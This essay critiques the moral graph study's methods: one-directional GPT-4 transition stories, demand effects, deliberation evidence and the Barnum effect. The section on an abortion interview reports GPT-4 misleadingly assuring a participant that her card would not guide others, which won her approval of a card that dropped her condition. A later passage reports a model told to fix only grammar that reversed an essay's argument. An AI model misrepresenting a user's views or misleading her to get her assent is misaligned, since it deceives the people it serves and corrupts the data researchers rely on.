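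The story also has little to do with the parent's question about homework that led to the cards. The printed version is about an adult who enjoys reading about astronomy, and it includes no child or homework. That tells us little about a boy who already spends all his time on something that interests him, his computer. Yet the Meaning Alignment Institute presents the result as broad agreement that igniting a child's curiosity is wiser than just disciplining him.

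It isn't hard to write a story for the opposite move. Here is a sketch:

> I used to believe that curiosity was the key to success, so I followed whatever interested me. I took up the guitar and then Portuguese, and I bought a telescope that I used four times. I often felt scattered, and a little ashamed of all the things I had dropped. Then a friend who plays the cello told me that she practises for forty minutes every morning, whether she feels like it or not. I tried that with the guitar. The first weeks were dull, but in the third month I played a whole song for my daughter. I realised that I needed discipline as well as curiosity, because I had never stayed with anything long enough to find out what was interesting about it.

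This story appeals to the same underlying good as GPT-4's, a sense of achievement and personal growth. It also fits the researchers' definition of a wiser value about as well, since the narrator has learned what curiosity was for and can now choose by discipline. I suspect many participants would accept it, and that some of them would also accept the original.

They wouldn't necessarily be making a mistake. A rigid person may become wiser by learning to follow her interests, and a scattered person may become wiser by learning to persevere. But an arrow in the moral graph is a claim about two values, whereas the participants answered a question about one narrator with a particular fault. If the fault determines the answer, a yes shows that the narrator needed the new value, but not which value is wiser in general.

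### What two votes would show, and why a third is needed

The two stories form a reversed pair, because the proposed change runs in opposite directions. Suppose that a share *s* of participants accepts any well-told story of change. Of the others, a share *q* thinks that moving from discipline to curiosity is a gain in wisdom, and a share *r* thinks the same of moving from curiosity to discipline. The votes for each story are then:

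Forward = s + (1 − s)q

Backward = s + (1 − s)r

If *s* is 60% and both *q* and *r* are 30%, each story wins 72% of the vote (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). Researchers would draw an arrow to curiosity if they showed only the forward story, and to discipline if they showed only the backward one. Either way they would report a majority, even though only 30% of the people who judged the content supported each move. The 60% is illustrative, and the published results don't include enough information to estimate the real figure.

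If the same people judged both stories, you could see part of the problem from the totals alone. 72% said yes to each story, which adds up to 144%, so at least 44% of participants must have said yes to both.

Subtracting the backward vote from the forward vote gives (1 − *s*)(*q* − *r*). Since 1 − *s* can't be negative, the sign shows which direction the people who judge the content prefer. This assumes the two stories are equally persuasive. If GPT-4 writes better about curiosity than about discipline, *s* will be larger for the forward story, and the difference will partly measure the quality of the writing. Using several stories by different writers for each direction would reduce that risk.

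The size of the preference is harder to recover. Suppose 80% of participants accept the forward story and 64% accept the backward one. It could be that 60% of participants accept any story, and that among the rest, 50% accept the forward move and 10% accept the backward one. In that case, people who judge the content clearly prefer curiosity. But it could also be that only 20% accept any story, and that among the rest, 75% accept the forward move and 55% accept the backward one, so a majority of those who judge the content accepts each move. The two votes establish only that the gap between *q* and *r* is between 16 and 44 points.

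To narrow it down, researchers need to estimate *s* separately. They could show another group an equally polished story about a move between largely unrelated values. If people who judge the content reject that story, the share who accept it, U, is an estimate of *s*. Then *q* is (Forward − U) / (1 − U), and *r* follows in the same way. If U is 60%, the votes of 80% and 64% give a *q* of 50% and an *r* of 10%. The estimate is rough, because some people may sincerely see a gain in wisdom where the researchers saw none, and a story about unrelated values may be harder to make convincing.

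Klingefjord and colleagues write that participants agreed neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment was the better option, because moving between them is a shift in focus. If participants read a polished story about that move and rejected it, this would be the study's best evidence that they did not accept just any good story. But the researchers report no votes for this pair, and if the software never proposed the move, participants had nothing to reject.

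### Why few contested arrows is weak evidence

Neither account of the study mentions showing participants a story in both directions, and the way the software picked the pairs suggests that participants usually saw only one. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to ask a participant whether another value was more comprehensive than her own only when the software had found a candidate that might be, so the software would choose the direction before anyone voted. The institute did discard two pairs as contested and call them "bidirectional". That could mean that participants saw stories in both directions for those pairs, or only that many of them thought a single story ran the wrong way. The institute has released its vote data, so a reanalysis could count how many pairs appeared in both directions.

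Only 2 of 71 candidates were contested, but this is not very informative if participants normally saw one direction. In the four-option version of the question, people could object to the direction by calling the change a decrease in wisdom. People who accept any good story never do that. Those who judge the content may do it, but they had just read an argument for one side and none for the other. So we should expect few contested arrows whether people agree about values or are easily moved by stories, and the result can't help us choose between these explanations.

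The institute's entropy filter doesn't help either, because it favours arrows that come from uncritical acceptance. The table shows the effect of varying the share of people who accept any good story. Among those who judge the content, 30% call the change wiser, and the rest split equally between less wise, an unrelated concern and not sure.

| Accept any good story | Call the change wiser | Choose each other option | Entropy |
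|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 23% | 1.99 bits |
| 30% | 51% | 16% | 1.78 bits |
| 60% | 72% | 9% | 1.30 bits |
| 90% | 93% | 2% | 0.48 bits |

Opinion among the people who judge the content is split the same way in every row. With no uncritical acceptance, the answers are almost as spread out as they can be, and the filter would remove the arrow. As uncritical acceptance rises, the majority grows, fewer people object and entropy falls, so the arrow looks better on every criterion the institute used. A filter for scattered answers can remove arrows when people are confused or divided, but not when nearly everybody was led to the same answer.

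As further evidence that participants could do the task, Klingefjord and colleagues report that the votes produced a coherent graph with only one small cycle (a loop of arrows that leads from a value back to itself). The institute had expected real conflicts to show up as cycles, because opposing groups' votes would point in opposite directions.

However, GPT-4 proposed the moves. If it ranks values consistently by how wise they are, and only writes stories that go from less wise to wiser values on that ranking, then people who said yes to every story would produce a graph with no cycles, and its coherence would come from GPT-4 rather than from them.

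Cycles are also rare in a graph this sparse. Placing 100 arrows at random among 85 cards would create about 1.4 cycles of three to five cards on average. If the arrows joined only cards from the same scenario, with cards and arrows split evenly among three scenarios, the average would be about four. The one small cycle found is below both averages, but not by enough to show that 500 people shared a sense of moral direction.

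### Is being moved by a story a form of learning?

Defenders of the method can reply that the stories are meant to help people deliberate, and that people are supposed to change their minds when they deliberate. On this view, it isn't bias if someone reads about a person who outgrew an old value, sees the point and votes accordingly. Klingefjord and colleagues say they borrowed the approach from deliberative democracy, in which participants learn from each other and so make better-informed judgments. In their follow-up survey, 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about the values of others.

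The argument can be set out like this:

1. People often find out what matters to them by hearing how somebody else came to see it.
2. A change of values can be justified by showing what it clarified or balanced, without appeal to an ultimate moral rule.
3. A transition story shows what the change clarified or balanced.
4. A participant who says yes because of the story is therefore responding to a reason.
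5. So agreement reached with the help of stories is considered agreement, and worth more than agreement without them.

I accept that people learn from other people's stories, since most of us can think of a friend whose account of a divorce or a career change altered what we thought was important. The claim that a change of values needs no ultimate rule to justify it comes from Charles Taylor, who holds that moral reasoning consists of locally justified steps from one outlook to a better one. Philosophers dispute this, but I'll grant it here because the reply has problems even if Taylor is right.

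The first problem is the claim that the story shows what the change clarified. When a friend tells you that discipline wore her out and curiosity revived her, you learn something about how those values work in a real life. GPT-4 made up its narrator's exhaustion to make the story work. Fiction can still teach people, since a reader may recognise her own experience in it and check the claim against what she remembers. But then the evidence comes from her own life, and a good story supporting the opposite change might remind her of different episodes. The researchers suggest using real stories from participants instead, which would help, although someone would still have to choose which ones to show.

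The weakest step is inferring that someone who was moved by a story was responding to a reason. Someone who responds to reasons would have answered differently if the reasons had been bad. A reversed pair of stories can show whether a participant would have done so, which a single story can't.

Suppose Ann reads both stories and says yes to both. She may go along with any well-written story, in which case neither vote is evidence about discipline or curiosity. Or she may have learned that each value helps people who have had too much of the other. That view is sensible and perhaps even wise, but it doesn't support an arrow in either direction. By the researchers' definition, a wiser value makes the old one unnecessary, but Ann thinks people need both.

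The Meaning Alignment Institute writes that it does not make arrows that would create loops. Two arrows that run in opposite directions between the same cards, in the same context, form the smallest possible loop. If the institute had shown people both stories and a majority had endorsed each, it would have had to leave the pair out under its own rule. Showing only one story would produce an arrow from the same people with the same opinions.

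Ben says yes to the curiosity story and no to the discipline story. His yes depended on the direction of the change, so it is the kind of vote an arrow should represent. It still doesn't show that he learned anything, because he may have preferred curiosity all along, found one story better written, or stuck with whichever he read first. Randomising the order would deal with the last possibility. To show learning, researchers would also have to ask him about the two values before he read either story.

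So the moral-learning reply is right about people like Ben and some people like Ann, but it justifies an arrow only for Ben. We can't tell from the published votes how many participants were like him. If most were, the graph is mostly sound, and showing the reversed stories would have changed it very little.

### What happens when people hear both sides

If the stories are a kind of deliberation, they can be compared with deliberations in which people hear the arguments on both sides. Agreement sometimes grows in these, but often it doesn't. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarisation, which were split roughly evenly between those that found polarisation increased and those that found it decreased.

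Goyal and colleagues' own data come from deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. The researchers analysed two large online events that Stanford researchers ran with Meta, one in 2022 on safety in virtual worlds and one in 2023 on generative AI. At each event, a randomly assigned control group answered both surveys without the briefing or discussion. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries deliberated and 6,101 served as controls. In 2023, the numbers were 1,529 and 1,094. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and Goyal and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the ratings, which is larger when ratings lie further from the average.

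| Event | Disagreement rose after deliberation | Disagreement rose in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28 of 71 questions | 2 of 71 questions |
| 2023 | 4 of 44 questions | 1 of 44 questions |

(It is a coincidence that the 2022 event had 71 questions and the moral graph 71 candidate arrows.)

The control groups received no arguments, yet their disagreement fell on nearly every question, typically by about 6 or 7%. Answering the same questions twice was enough to bring people's ratings a little closer together. Without a control group, researchers who measure agreement before and after some process could mistake this change for the effect of the process.

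After deliberation in 2022, disagreement grew on 39% of the questions and fell on most of the others. In 2023, it grew on only 9%, and the typical fall was larger than among the controls. Discussion can therefore bring people together, but it doesn't do so reliably. Given these results, it seems unusual that only 3% of candidates were contested in the moral graph study, which covered topics like abortion. The comparison is loose, because the polls asked about policies rather than values and measured how spread out the ratings were, while the moral graph study counted objections to the direction of a change. Values may be easier to agree on than policies, but the moral graph participants also read a case for only one side. Either difference could explain the low rate of objections.

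Goyal and colleagues also measured whether participants changed places when ordered by their support for a proposal. If everyone moves a little towards the average, disagreement shrinks but the order stays the same, which may be mere conformity. If former sceptics overtake former supporters, people may have reconsidered. The researchers used Kendall's τ, a statistic that equals 1 when the order is unchanged and is close to 0 when the old order doesn't help predict the new one. In 2022, the typical τ was 0.248 after deliberation and 0.296 in the control group, which only answered the survey twice. This means that about 62% of pairs of participants kept their order after deliberating, compared with about 65% in the control group.

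The difference is small but consistent, appearing on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. Most of the reshuffling also happened without any deliberation, so people's ratings on these topics weren't very stable to begin with. The moral graph study can't be checked this way because nobody recorded what participants thought of a pair of values before they read the story about it.

A third event offers some evidence about what moves people in a discussion. In 2021, 617 participants recruited through 38 American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 small groups. Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate 6,232 of their statements for whether they supported the proposal, introduced new ideas, or included "examples or anecdotes" to back up the speaker's point. Support was rated from 0 for opposition to 2 for support. When the average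 support expressed in a group was one point higher, its members' average opinion shifted by a further 1.6 points on the 0 to 10 scale. Among people who said nothing about the proposal, the further shift was 1.19 points.

Examples and anecdotes strengthened this relationship. Each point of support was associated with a shift of about 2.1 points in rooms that scored one point above average for examples and anecdotes, on a five-point scale, and about 1.1 points in rooms that scored one point below average. New ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues interpret this as people taking up well-reasoned arguments, but their measure counted examples and anecdotes, which can make bad arguments persuasive too. They also mention a smaller 2024 study by Nakazawa and colleagues, in which 65 people deliberated in eight groups and sharing personal experiences had a significant effect on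 opinions.

These results do not show how much a GPT-4 story changes people's opinions. The speakers were human, the event had no control group, and people in rooms where opinion was already shifting towards a proposal may have spoken more warmly about it. But the people who said nothing are a fair comparison for the moral graph participants, who read and voted but did not argue. These listeners' opinions tended to move towards whatever others in the room supported, and more so when the speakers gave examples or told stories. In most rooms listeners could hear somebody object, whereas moral graph participants heard only from the narrator.

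## Demand effects, or answering as the researchers seem to hope

A participant in the moral graph study who was unmoved by the story about curiosity could still have said yes because she thought the researchers wanted her to, which would be a demand effect. The idea goes back to Martin Orne, who argued in 1962 that people in experiments try to be "good subjects". According to Mummolo and Peterson's summary of his account in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018), participants look to the recruitment material, the researchers' manner and the experiment itself for signs of what the researchers expect, and then try to behave accordingly.

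A demand effect depends on a participant guessing what the researchers hope to find and being willing to act on that guess. If she guesses wrong, she can push the result away from what they hope for while trying to help. If she doesn't care what they want, she won't change her answer to suit them, and a few people enjoy giving the opposite answer.

A leading question can sway people who haven't guessed what the researchers hope to find, or who have no wish to go along with it. Someone who thinks the astronomy story is a reading test may still think better of curiosity after reading it. A neutral question can also produce demand effects. "Which of these two values is wiser, if either?" favours no answer, but people will hear it differently if the advertisement said that the study hopes to show how much Americans have in common. Researchers therefore need to rewrite the question to remove the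 lead and hide the study's purpose to remove the demand.

### The cues in the moral graph study

Participants had several cues to what the researchers hoped for, some documented in the published accounts and others inferred from the design.

| Cue | Documented | Inferred | Result it could raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task concerned ChatGPT | Participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its answers | They took this as an invitation to help improve it | Approval of one's own card, votes on stories |
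| A courteous interviewer | GPT-4 conducted the interviews by chat | It thanked and praised participants, as chatbots usually do | Approval of one's own card, votes on stories |
| Other people's votes | Participants saw a card that others had voted wiser than their own | They felt they ought to go along with it | Acceptance of the final graph |
| Ratings of the process | The team that ran the process asked people to rate it | People were kinder than they would have been to a stranger asking | Both 89% figures |

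The table doesn't show that anyone acted on a cue. People who learn that others preferred a different value may also change their minds for a good reason, since other people's judgment is some evidence about what is wise.

Few participants can have known that the researchers hoped Republicans and Democrats would converge, but majorities in both parties could still have said yes if each participant merely guessed that yes was the helpful answer. Saying yes out of habit could produce the same result. The guess is easy to make after a story in which the change turns out well. Some participants may instead have guessed that the researchers were checking whether they could think critically, and said no to oblige. We can therefore only infer which answer participants thought the researchers wanted, though yes seems much more likely.

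### Measuring demand by adding more of it

In an ordinary study, researchers can't tell how far people bend their answers to please them, because they don't know what the same people would have said otherwise. But they can add some demand on purpose and measure how far the answers move. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, which reports seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, most of them workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

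Each person did one of eleven standard tasks from experimental economics, such as dividing a dollar with a stranger, investing in a risky project or pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. Some read an extra sentence saying "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give, invest or work more than they normally would. Others read the same sentence with "less". The researchers call this a weak demand treatment. The wording is honest, because they did expect people who read "more" to do more.

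The two groups' answers differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary from person to person. In most tasks, the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish the gap from zero. In the task with the dollar, people who read "more" gave away 38 cents on average, and people who read "less" gave away 32.

A stronger version told participants "You will do us a favor if you" give more, or less, than usual. The average gap grew to 0.6 standard deviations. Participants asked to give more gave 43 cents, and those asked to give less gave 25 cents. In a further experiment, 999 people chose once without any message and again after such a request. About 65% moved in the direction requested, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the other way. Most people will do a researcher a small favour if she asks openly, but merely stating what she expects has much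 less effect.

### Putting bounds on a rate of agreement

The same method can put upper and lower bounds on a rate of agreement. Suppose researchers show a transition story to three groups of 400 people and ask whether the person became wiser. The first group reads that the researchers expect people who see these instructions to say yes more often than they normally would, and 76% say yes. The second reads that the researchers expect them to say yes less often, and 64% do. The third gets no message, and 73% say yes.

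Under two assumptions, the rate without any demand effect lies between 64% and 76%, so the ordinary figure of 73% could be too high by at most 9 points or too low by at most 3. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 60% to 80%, which is still entirely above 50%. If the range had been 47% to 59%, an ordinary figure of 55% would not have been enough to establish a majority.

One assumption is that people on average comply with the messages rather than defy them, and the 5% figure supports it. The other, which de Quidt and colleagues say no one can test directly, is that the added message outweighs whatever cues the study already contained. They derive this condition from a simple model. Let a participant's belief run from −1, certain that the researchers want a no, to +1, certain that they want a yes. Suppose the existing cues alone would give her a belief of *c* in favour of yes, and a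 message alone would give her a belief of *m* in favour of no. Together they give:

Belief = (c − m) / (1 − cm)

If *c* is 0.6 and *m* is 0.8, her belief is −0.38, so she leans towards no and the group's rate falls below the undisturbed rate, as intended. If *m* is only 0.4, her belief is +0.26, so she still thinks the researchers want a yes. Both groups then say yes too often, so the true rate lies below the whole range, and the researchers have no sign of this.

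After reading a transition story about someone who gave up a joyless routine and flourished, participants may well not believe a sentence saying that the researchers expect them to be unimpressed. A request for a favour would be safer, but it would give a wider range.

Moral questions raise a further difficulty, because the method works only if the message doesn't change people's sincere views, and a person might reasonably treat a researcher's expectation as information. If she reads that the researchers expect few people to call the change wise, she may look for flaws in it and find some. That change in her answer would come from thinking harder, so it wouldn't be a demand effect.

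### When researchers give their hypothesis away

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether demand effects change the findings of political survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give people different versions of a text and compare their answers. They repeated five well-known designs in five surveys, with 12,828 people in all. In one design, participants read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions stressed the group's right to free speech. The others concerned the choice of partisan news, support for attacking a democracy, attitudes to welfare recipients and callbacks for job applicants.

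Before each experiment, a random part of the sample received a hint about its purpose, the full hypothesis, or one of two opposite hypotheses, depending on the survey. If people try to confirm what researchers believe, knowing the hypothesis should increase the difference in answers between the two versions of the text, but it didn't. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants 25 cents if their answers supported the theory. On Mechanical Turk, this increased the effect of describing a country as a democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect in the welfare experiment by about 5 points. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the money made no detectable difference.

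They also checked whether people who guess hypotheses well had inflated the results. Participants who correctly guessed the purpose of their first experiment showed an effect about 6 points larger in their second, a difference that could easily be chance. If the difference were real and entirely due to demand, it would add two or three points to a typical finding.

*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could wipe out a known result by asking one group, as a favour, to give high answers and the other to give low ones. One such result is that people overpay for long shots and underpay for near-certainties. Students in Pittsburgh who were asked for low answers still offered $1.74 for a one-in-ten chance of winning $10, which is worth $1 on average. Those asked for high answers still offered only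 $6.11 for a nine-in-ten chance, which is worth $9. The pattern survived, and so did every other directional result in the study, including in samples from Mechanical Turk and from Prolific, where the moral graph study found its participants. The one exception was that, in the larger online samples, opposite requests could create a difference between two choices where there was truly none.

More recent work points the same way. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* gave 2,254 participants explicit demand cues in three common kinds of study, including the game of dividing money with a stranger. In a review titled *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. The review has the same abstract as *Experimenter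 Demand Effects*, a handbook chapter they submitted in December 2024, so their conclusion may not rest on anything newer.

Winichakul and colleagues cite an earlier survey which found that most published experiments in economics hide the hypothesis, for example by using abstract wording or by showing each person only one version of the task. The moral graph participants also saw only one version, but the story they read revealed the favoured answer, so a conclusion about well-designed experiments that hide the hypothesis may not apply to that study.

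### Why a rate is more exposed than a difference

Most of this reassurance concerns differences between randomised groups. A difference has some protection built in, because a push that affects both groups equally cancels out:

Observed difference = true difference + (demand in group 1 − demand in group 2)

A rate of agreement has no second group, so all of the demand stays in the result:

Observed rate = true rate + demand

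Suppose that 60% of one group and 50% of another sincerely agree with a statement, and that the wish to be helpful adds 10 points to each. The survey shows 70% and 60%. The difference of 10 points is still correct, so an experimenter who cares only about the difference would not be misled. But the second group, which is evenly split, appears to have a comfortable majority in agreement. If the 10 points appeared only when people learned the hypothesis, Mummolo and Peterson would have recorded no demand effect, because they measured whether learning the hypothesis changed the difference.

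The moral graph's arrows and both 89% figures are rates, so participants' wish to be kind to the people running the study could distort them directly. The comparison with the Pol.is groups is more reliable because it is a difference. That wish probably affected all the groups, so its effect would tend to cancel out. But only one side had spent the session talking to an attentive interviewer, and any goodwill from that conversation would not cancel out.

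De Quidt and colleagues did measure levels, so their study is the best available guide to how far demand shifts answers. For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the share who say yes. It is 50 points when opinion is evenly split and 40 points when 80% agree, so a gap of 0.13 standard deviations is between 5 and 7 percentage points. This is the full gap between the group that heard "more" and the group that heard "less", so the demand effect in an ordinary study should be no larger, provided the weak message is stronger than the ordinary cues.

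The average may be too low for questions about values. The weak message had its largest effects, between 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations, in three tasks about generosity and fairness: dividing a dollar, responding to someone else's proposed split, and repaying a stranger's trust. It had almost no effect in the key-pressing tasks. If moral judgments resemble the first three tasks, the gap at an even split is 12 to 14 points. Demand may affect people even more when they are only giving an opinion and no money is at stake, but in the tasks where the researchers compared real with imaginary money, participants responded to demand about equally.

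As with yes-saying, a correction of this size would mainly affect the arrows that passed narrowly. But so few people voted on each arrow that chance is a bigger source of error than demand effects for any single one. Demand effects matter more across the whole graph, because chance errors tend to average out over 100 arrows and a shared push towards yes does not.

### Whether participants noticed the cues

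Gaurav Sood objected to Mummolo and Peterson's results in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. His objection was that many participants hadn't taken in the hypothesis, so they couldn't act on it. When Mummolo and Peterson later asked people to pick the hypothesis from a list of six or seven, about a third of those who had received no information about it chose correctly. Stating the hypothesis explicitly raised that share by 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two Mechanical Turk surveys, and mostly by less than 10 in the Qualtrics samples.

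Any effect is diluted when most participants ignore the message. Suppose the message gets through to an extra 15% of participants and makes each of them 20 points more likely to give the answer the researchers hope for. The average moves by only 3 points, which is easy to miss. The study would then show that most people ignored the message, but reveal little about how it affected those who read it.

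Mummolo and Peterson regard inattention as part of the explanation, which is fair for ordinary surveys, since someone who misses a plain statement of the hypothesis is unlikely to notice a subtle hint of it. But inattention can't explain the small response to the weak messages in de Quidt and colleagues' work. Their strong messages had a large effect on the same kind of participants in the same tasks, so people must have been reading them. About 90% of the Mechanical Turk workers had also passed an attention test. In a more representative panel, where only about 35% passed, the attentive participants responded to demand significantly more than the rest.

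Participants who skip a survey's instructions are less likely to pick up on what the researchers hope to find. This probably protected the moral graph study less than it protects an ordinary survey, because participants couldn't easily hold a conversation about their values without reading the interviewer's messages.

### A chatbot as interviewer

According to theories of demand, automated studies are the safest kind. Mummolo and Peterson explain that demand in a laboratory comes mainly from the small cues researchers give off when they deal with participants in person, and an online form has no face or tone of voice. They wrote this in 2018, when an automated survey meant a fixed text that showed everybody the same words whatever they had just typed. GPT-4's next message depended on the participant's last one, so it could reward some answers and not others.

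The interview was designed so that a personal account brought the participant closer to a finished card, while a slogan could bring another question. Within a few exchanges, she could learn which kind of answer the researchers preferred without being told. A participant who has worked out what moves the interview along is also well placed to work out what to say about the stories.

On the other hand, people may feel less need to please a machine than a person, since they can't disappoint it. Some evidence suggests that a researcher's physical presence matters more than her identity on a screen. Mummolo and Peterson cite a study by White and colleagues in which changing the apparent race and gender of the researcher in an online consent form had no discernible effect. By contrast, de Quidt and colleagues cite a study in Sierra Leone by Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, in which the presence of a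 white foreigner changed how much people gave away in a game like the one with the dollar.

De Quidt and colleagues compared that study with four others that varied how anonymous participants were. Across the five, changing anonymity altered giving by about 21% on average, compared with 17% for the weak demand message and 42% for the strong one. The studies differ in many ways, and anonymity can affect people for reasons unrelated to demand. Still, the weak message changed giving slightly less than those face-to-face settings did, so it may also be too weak to bound the influence of an interviewer who responds to participants.

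A chatbot responds to people as a human interviewer does, but no one is there, as with a form. To find out which similarity affects answers more, researchers would have to randomly assign people from the same pool to a form, a chatbot or a human interviewer, ask all three groups the same neutral questions, and compare how often each group agrees. They would also need to test a version of the chatbot that never thanks or praises anyone, to see how much of the difference comes from courtesy and how much from the follow-up questions.

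## When a language model writes down a person's values

GPT-4 interviewed the participants and wrote their values cards. If a card misstates what its owner cares about, a vote on it reveals little about her values, even if the question is worded neutrally. Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full, so readers can compare the finished card with the interview it came from.

### An interview about abortion

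The participant was a Christian answering the question about the Christian girl considering an abortion. The researchers' prompt rated her first message the most ideological on that question, so hers is an unusually hard case. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. She said that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that the girl "would be committing murder."

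GPT-4 thanked her, said she seemed to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings, and asked for a story from her own life. She argued instead that God says "Thou shalt not kill", that people in ancient times had ways to abort babies, and that God never exempted babies from the law.

GPT-4 then asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her, but she described one in which it hadn't. She had once thought she was pregnant, and although she was already a Christian, she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. GPT-4 replied that she seemed to have been "torn between your personal situation and your faith", though she hadn't said so. When it asked what stood out to her now, she said she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice.

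GPT-4 took this to mean that she valued "the process of maturation and reflection", and asked which feelings, thoughts or moments were meaningful. She said she thinks of how others would feel. She also remembered how scared and worried she had been, and that she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions. GPT-4's next summary listed her fear and worry among the things she pays attention to when she makes decisions, although she had described them as part of a decision she nearly got wrong.

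GPT-4 asked whether these elements opened up new possibilities for her. She said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible, which tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance. GPT-4 summarised this as consulting "religious texts", and asked whether it helped her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, in almost the same words.

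GPT-4 then showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. The card listed four items: situations where those beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

"Yes exactly," she answered. "As long as the person is a Christian." She said other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own. GPT-4 told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users, then asked whether she was satisfied with it. She said no, because she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false god. GPT-4 asked again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she wrote. GPT-4 thanked her for submitting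 her value, and the interview ended. The transcript contains no revised card.

GPT-4's reassurance was misleading. It had opened the interview by asking how ChatGPT should respond to someone else's question, and the researchers were collecting cards to shape a model that many people would use. Her worry about Muslims and Buddhists was therefore relevant, and GPT-4 got her qualified yes by telling her that the problem wouldn't arise.

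### What changed between her words and the card

The card doesn't mention abortion, killing, the Bible or Christianity. The interview contains four kinds of change that a restatement can make.

| Change | What she wrote | What GPT-4 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a condition | This applies only to Christians | Help the user adhere to their religious beliefs, whatever they are |
| Softening a prohibition | Don't do it, because it is murder | Look for actions that align with the user's beliefs |
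| Turning a claim about what is right into one about feelings or process | She had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice | She valued maturation and reflection |
| Supplying a reason she never gave | God forbids killing, and the baby has a soul | Feelings of loyalty and blessing |

Together these changes can reverse the advice. Suppose the girl's church permits abortion. ChatGPT would help her act on her church's teaching if it followed the card, but would tell her not to have the abortion if it followed the participant's words.

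Klingefjord and colleagues count some of this as success. They describe the card as "a substantial reduction in ideology" and say that the process managed to find out what she attends to when she chooses. They don't claim that a card preserves anyone's position on abortion. But by their own definition, a card should list the criteria a person uses in choosing, and hers included God's commands and the baby. The format has room for both, as this sketch shows:

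> Obeying God's Law. ChatGPT should help a Christian see what God requires when a life is at stake.
>
> - COMMANDS in the Bible that apply to the choice
> - THE BABY, who feels pain and has a soul
> - MOMENTS when I am thinking mostly about myself
> - PEOPLE whose feelings I have not considered

This card is as personal as the original and draws on the same interview, including the story from college, but far fewer other participants would probably have called it wise.

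One transcript can't show how often this happens. A parent who says she loves to see her son get excited about something may well get an accurate card. But language models make similar changes even in much simpler tasks. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the "persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, reversed the comparison so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, removed the "perhaps", and added that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The models also saw an expert's comments on each essay, which may have encouraged them to do more than correct grammar.

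### Why people approve of cards that don't fit

People can approve of a card for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, so the 89.1% approval rate is imperfect evidence that cards like "Religious Adherence" are rare.

GPT-4 asked whether the card accurately reflected what the participant valued, so anyone who tends to say yes would approve it. Objecting also took effort. The woman in the abortion interview stated the same condition three times, and the first two times she got another explanation and another request for approval. Someone with a milder complaint might well have stopped objecting.

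People also accept general descriptions as their own, which psychologists call the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. Bertram Forer demonstrated it in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 of his students a personality test, and a week later he gave them all the same report, presented as their individual results. On average, the students rated how well it described them at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Forer had assembled the report's 13 statements largely from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you."

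Psychologists have repeated the demonstration many times with similar results. Dickson and Kelly reviewed this work in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (1985) and found that people accept a description more readily when they believe it was written for them personally and when it is flattering. In 1955, Norman Sundberg gave students two descriptions, one based on their own test results and one generic fake, and they did no better than chance at picking the real one.

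Forer's students correctly saw themselves in their test results, since most people do want others to like them, but they mistakenly thought the results were specific to them. A card can likewise be accurate and still leave out everything that distinguishes its owner from other people.

The comparison between Forer's experiment and the moral graph study is imperfect, because participants in the moral graph study could ask for changes to their cards, which came from real conversations. But someone who has just spent several minutes answering personal questions has a better reason than Forer's students had to believe that the card is about her.

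### What happens when people compare a model's words with their own

Fluent writing is another reason for people to approve what a model writes for them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A chatbot then wrote another paragraph based on only the rating, only the list or only the participant's paragraph. Participants could edit the chatbot's version until it reflected their opinion.

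Participants edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly lightly. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own paragraph for explaining their opinion to someone. In about half of those cases, or a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

Most people preferred the chatbot's paragraph even when the chatbot had received only their rating. Two people who rated a proposal at 80 gave the chatbot the same information, so it had to guess their reasons. People who preferred its paragraph may have recognised the guesses as reasons they shared, or may have liked how the paragraph read.

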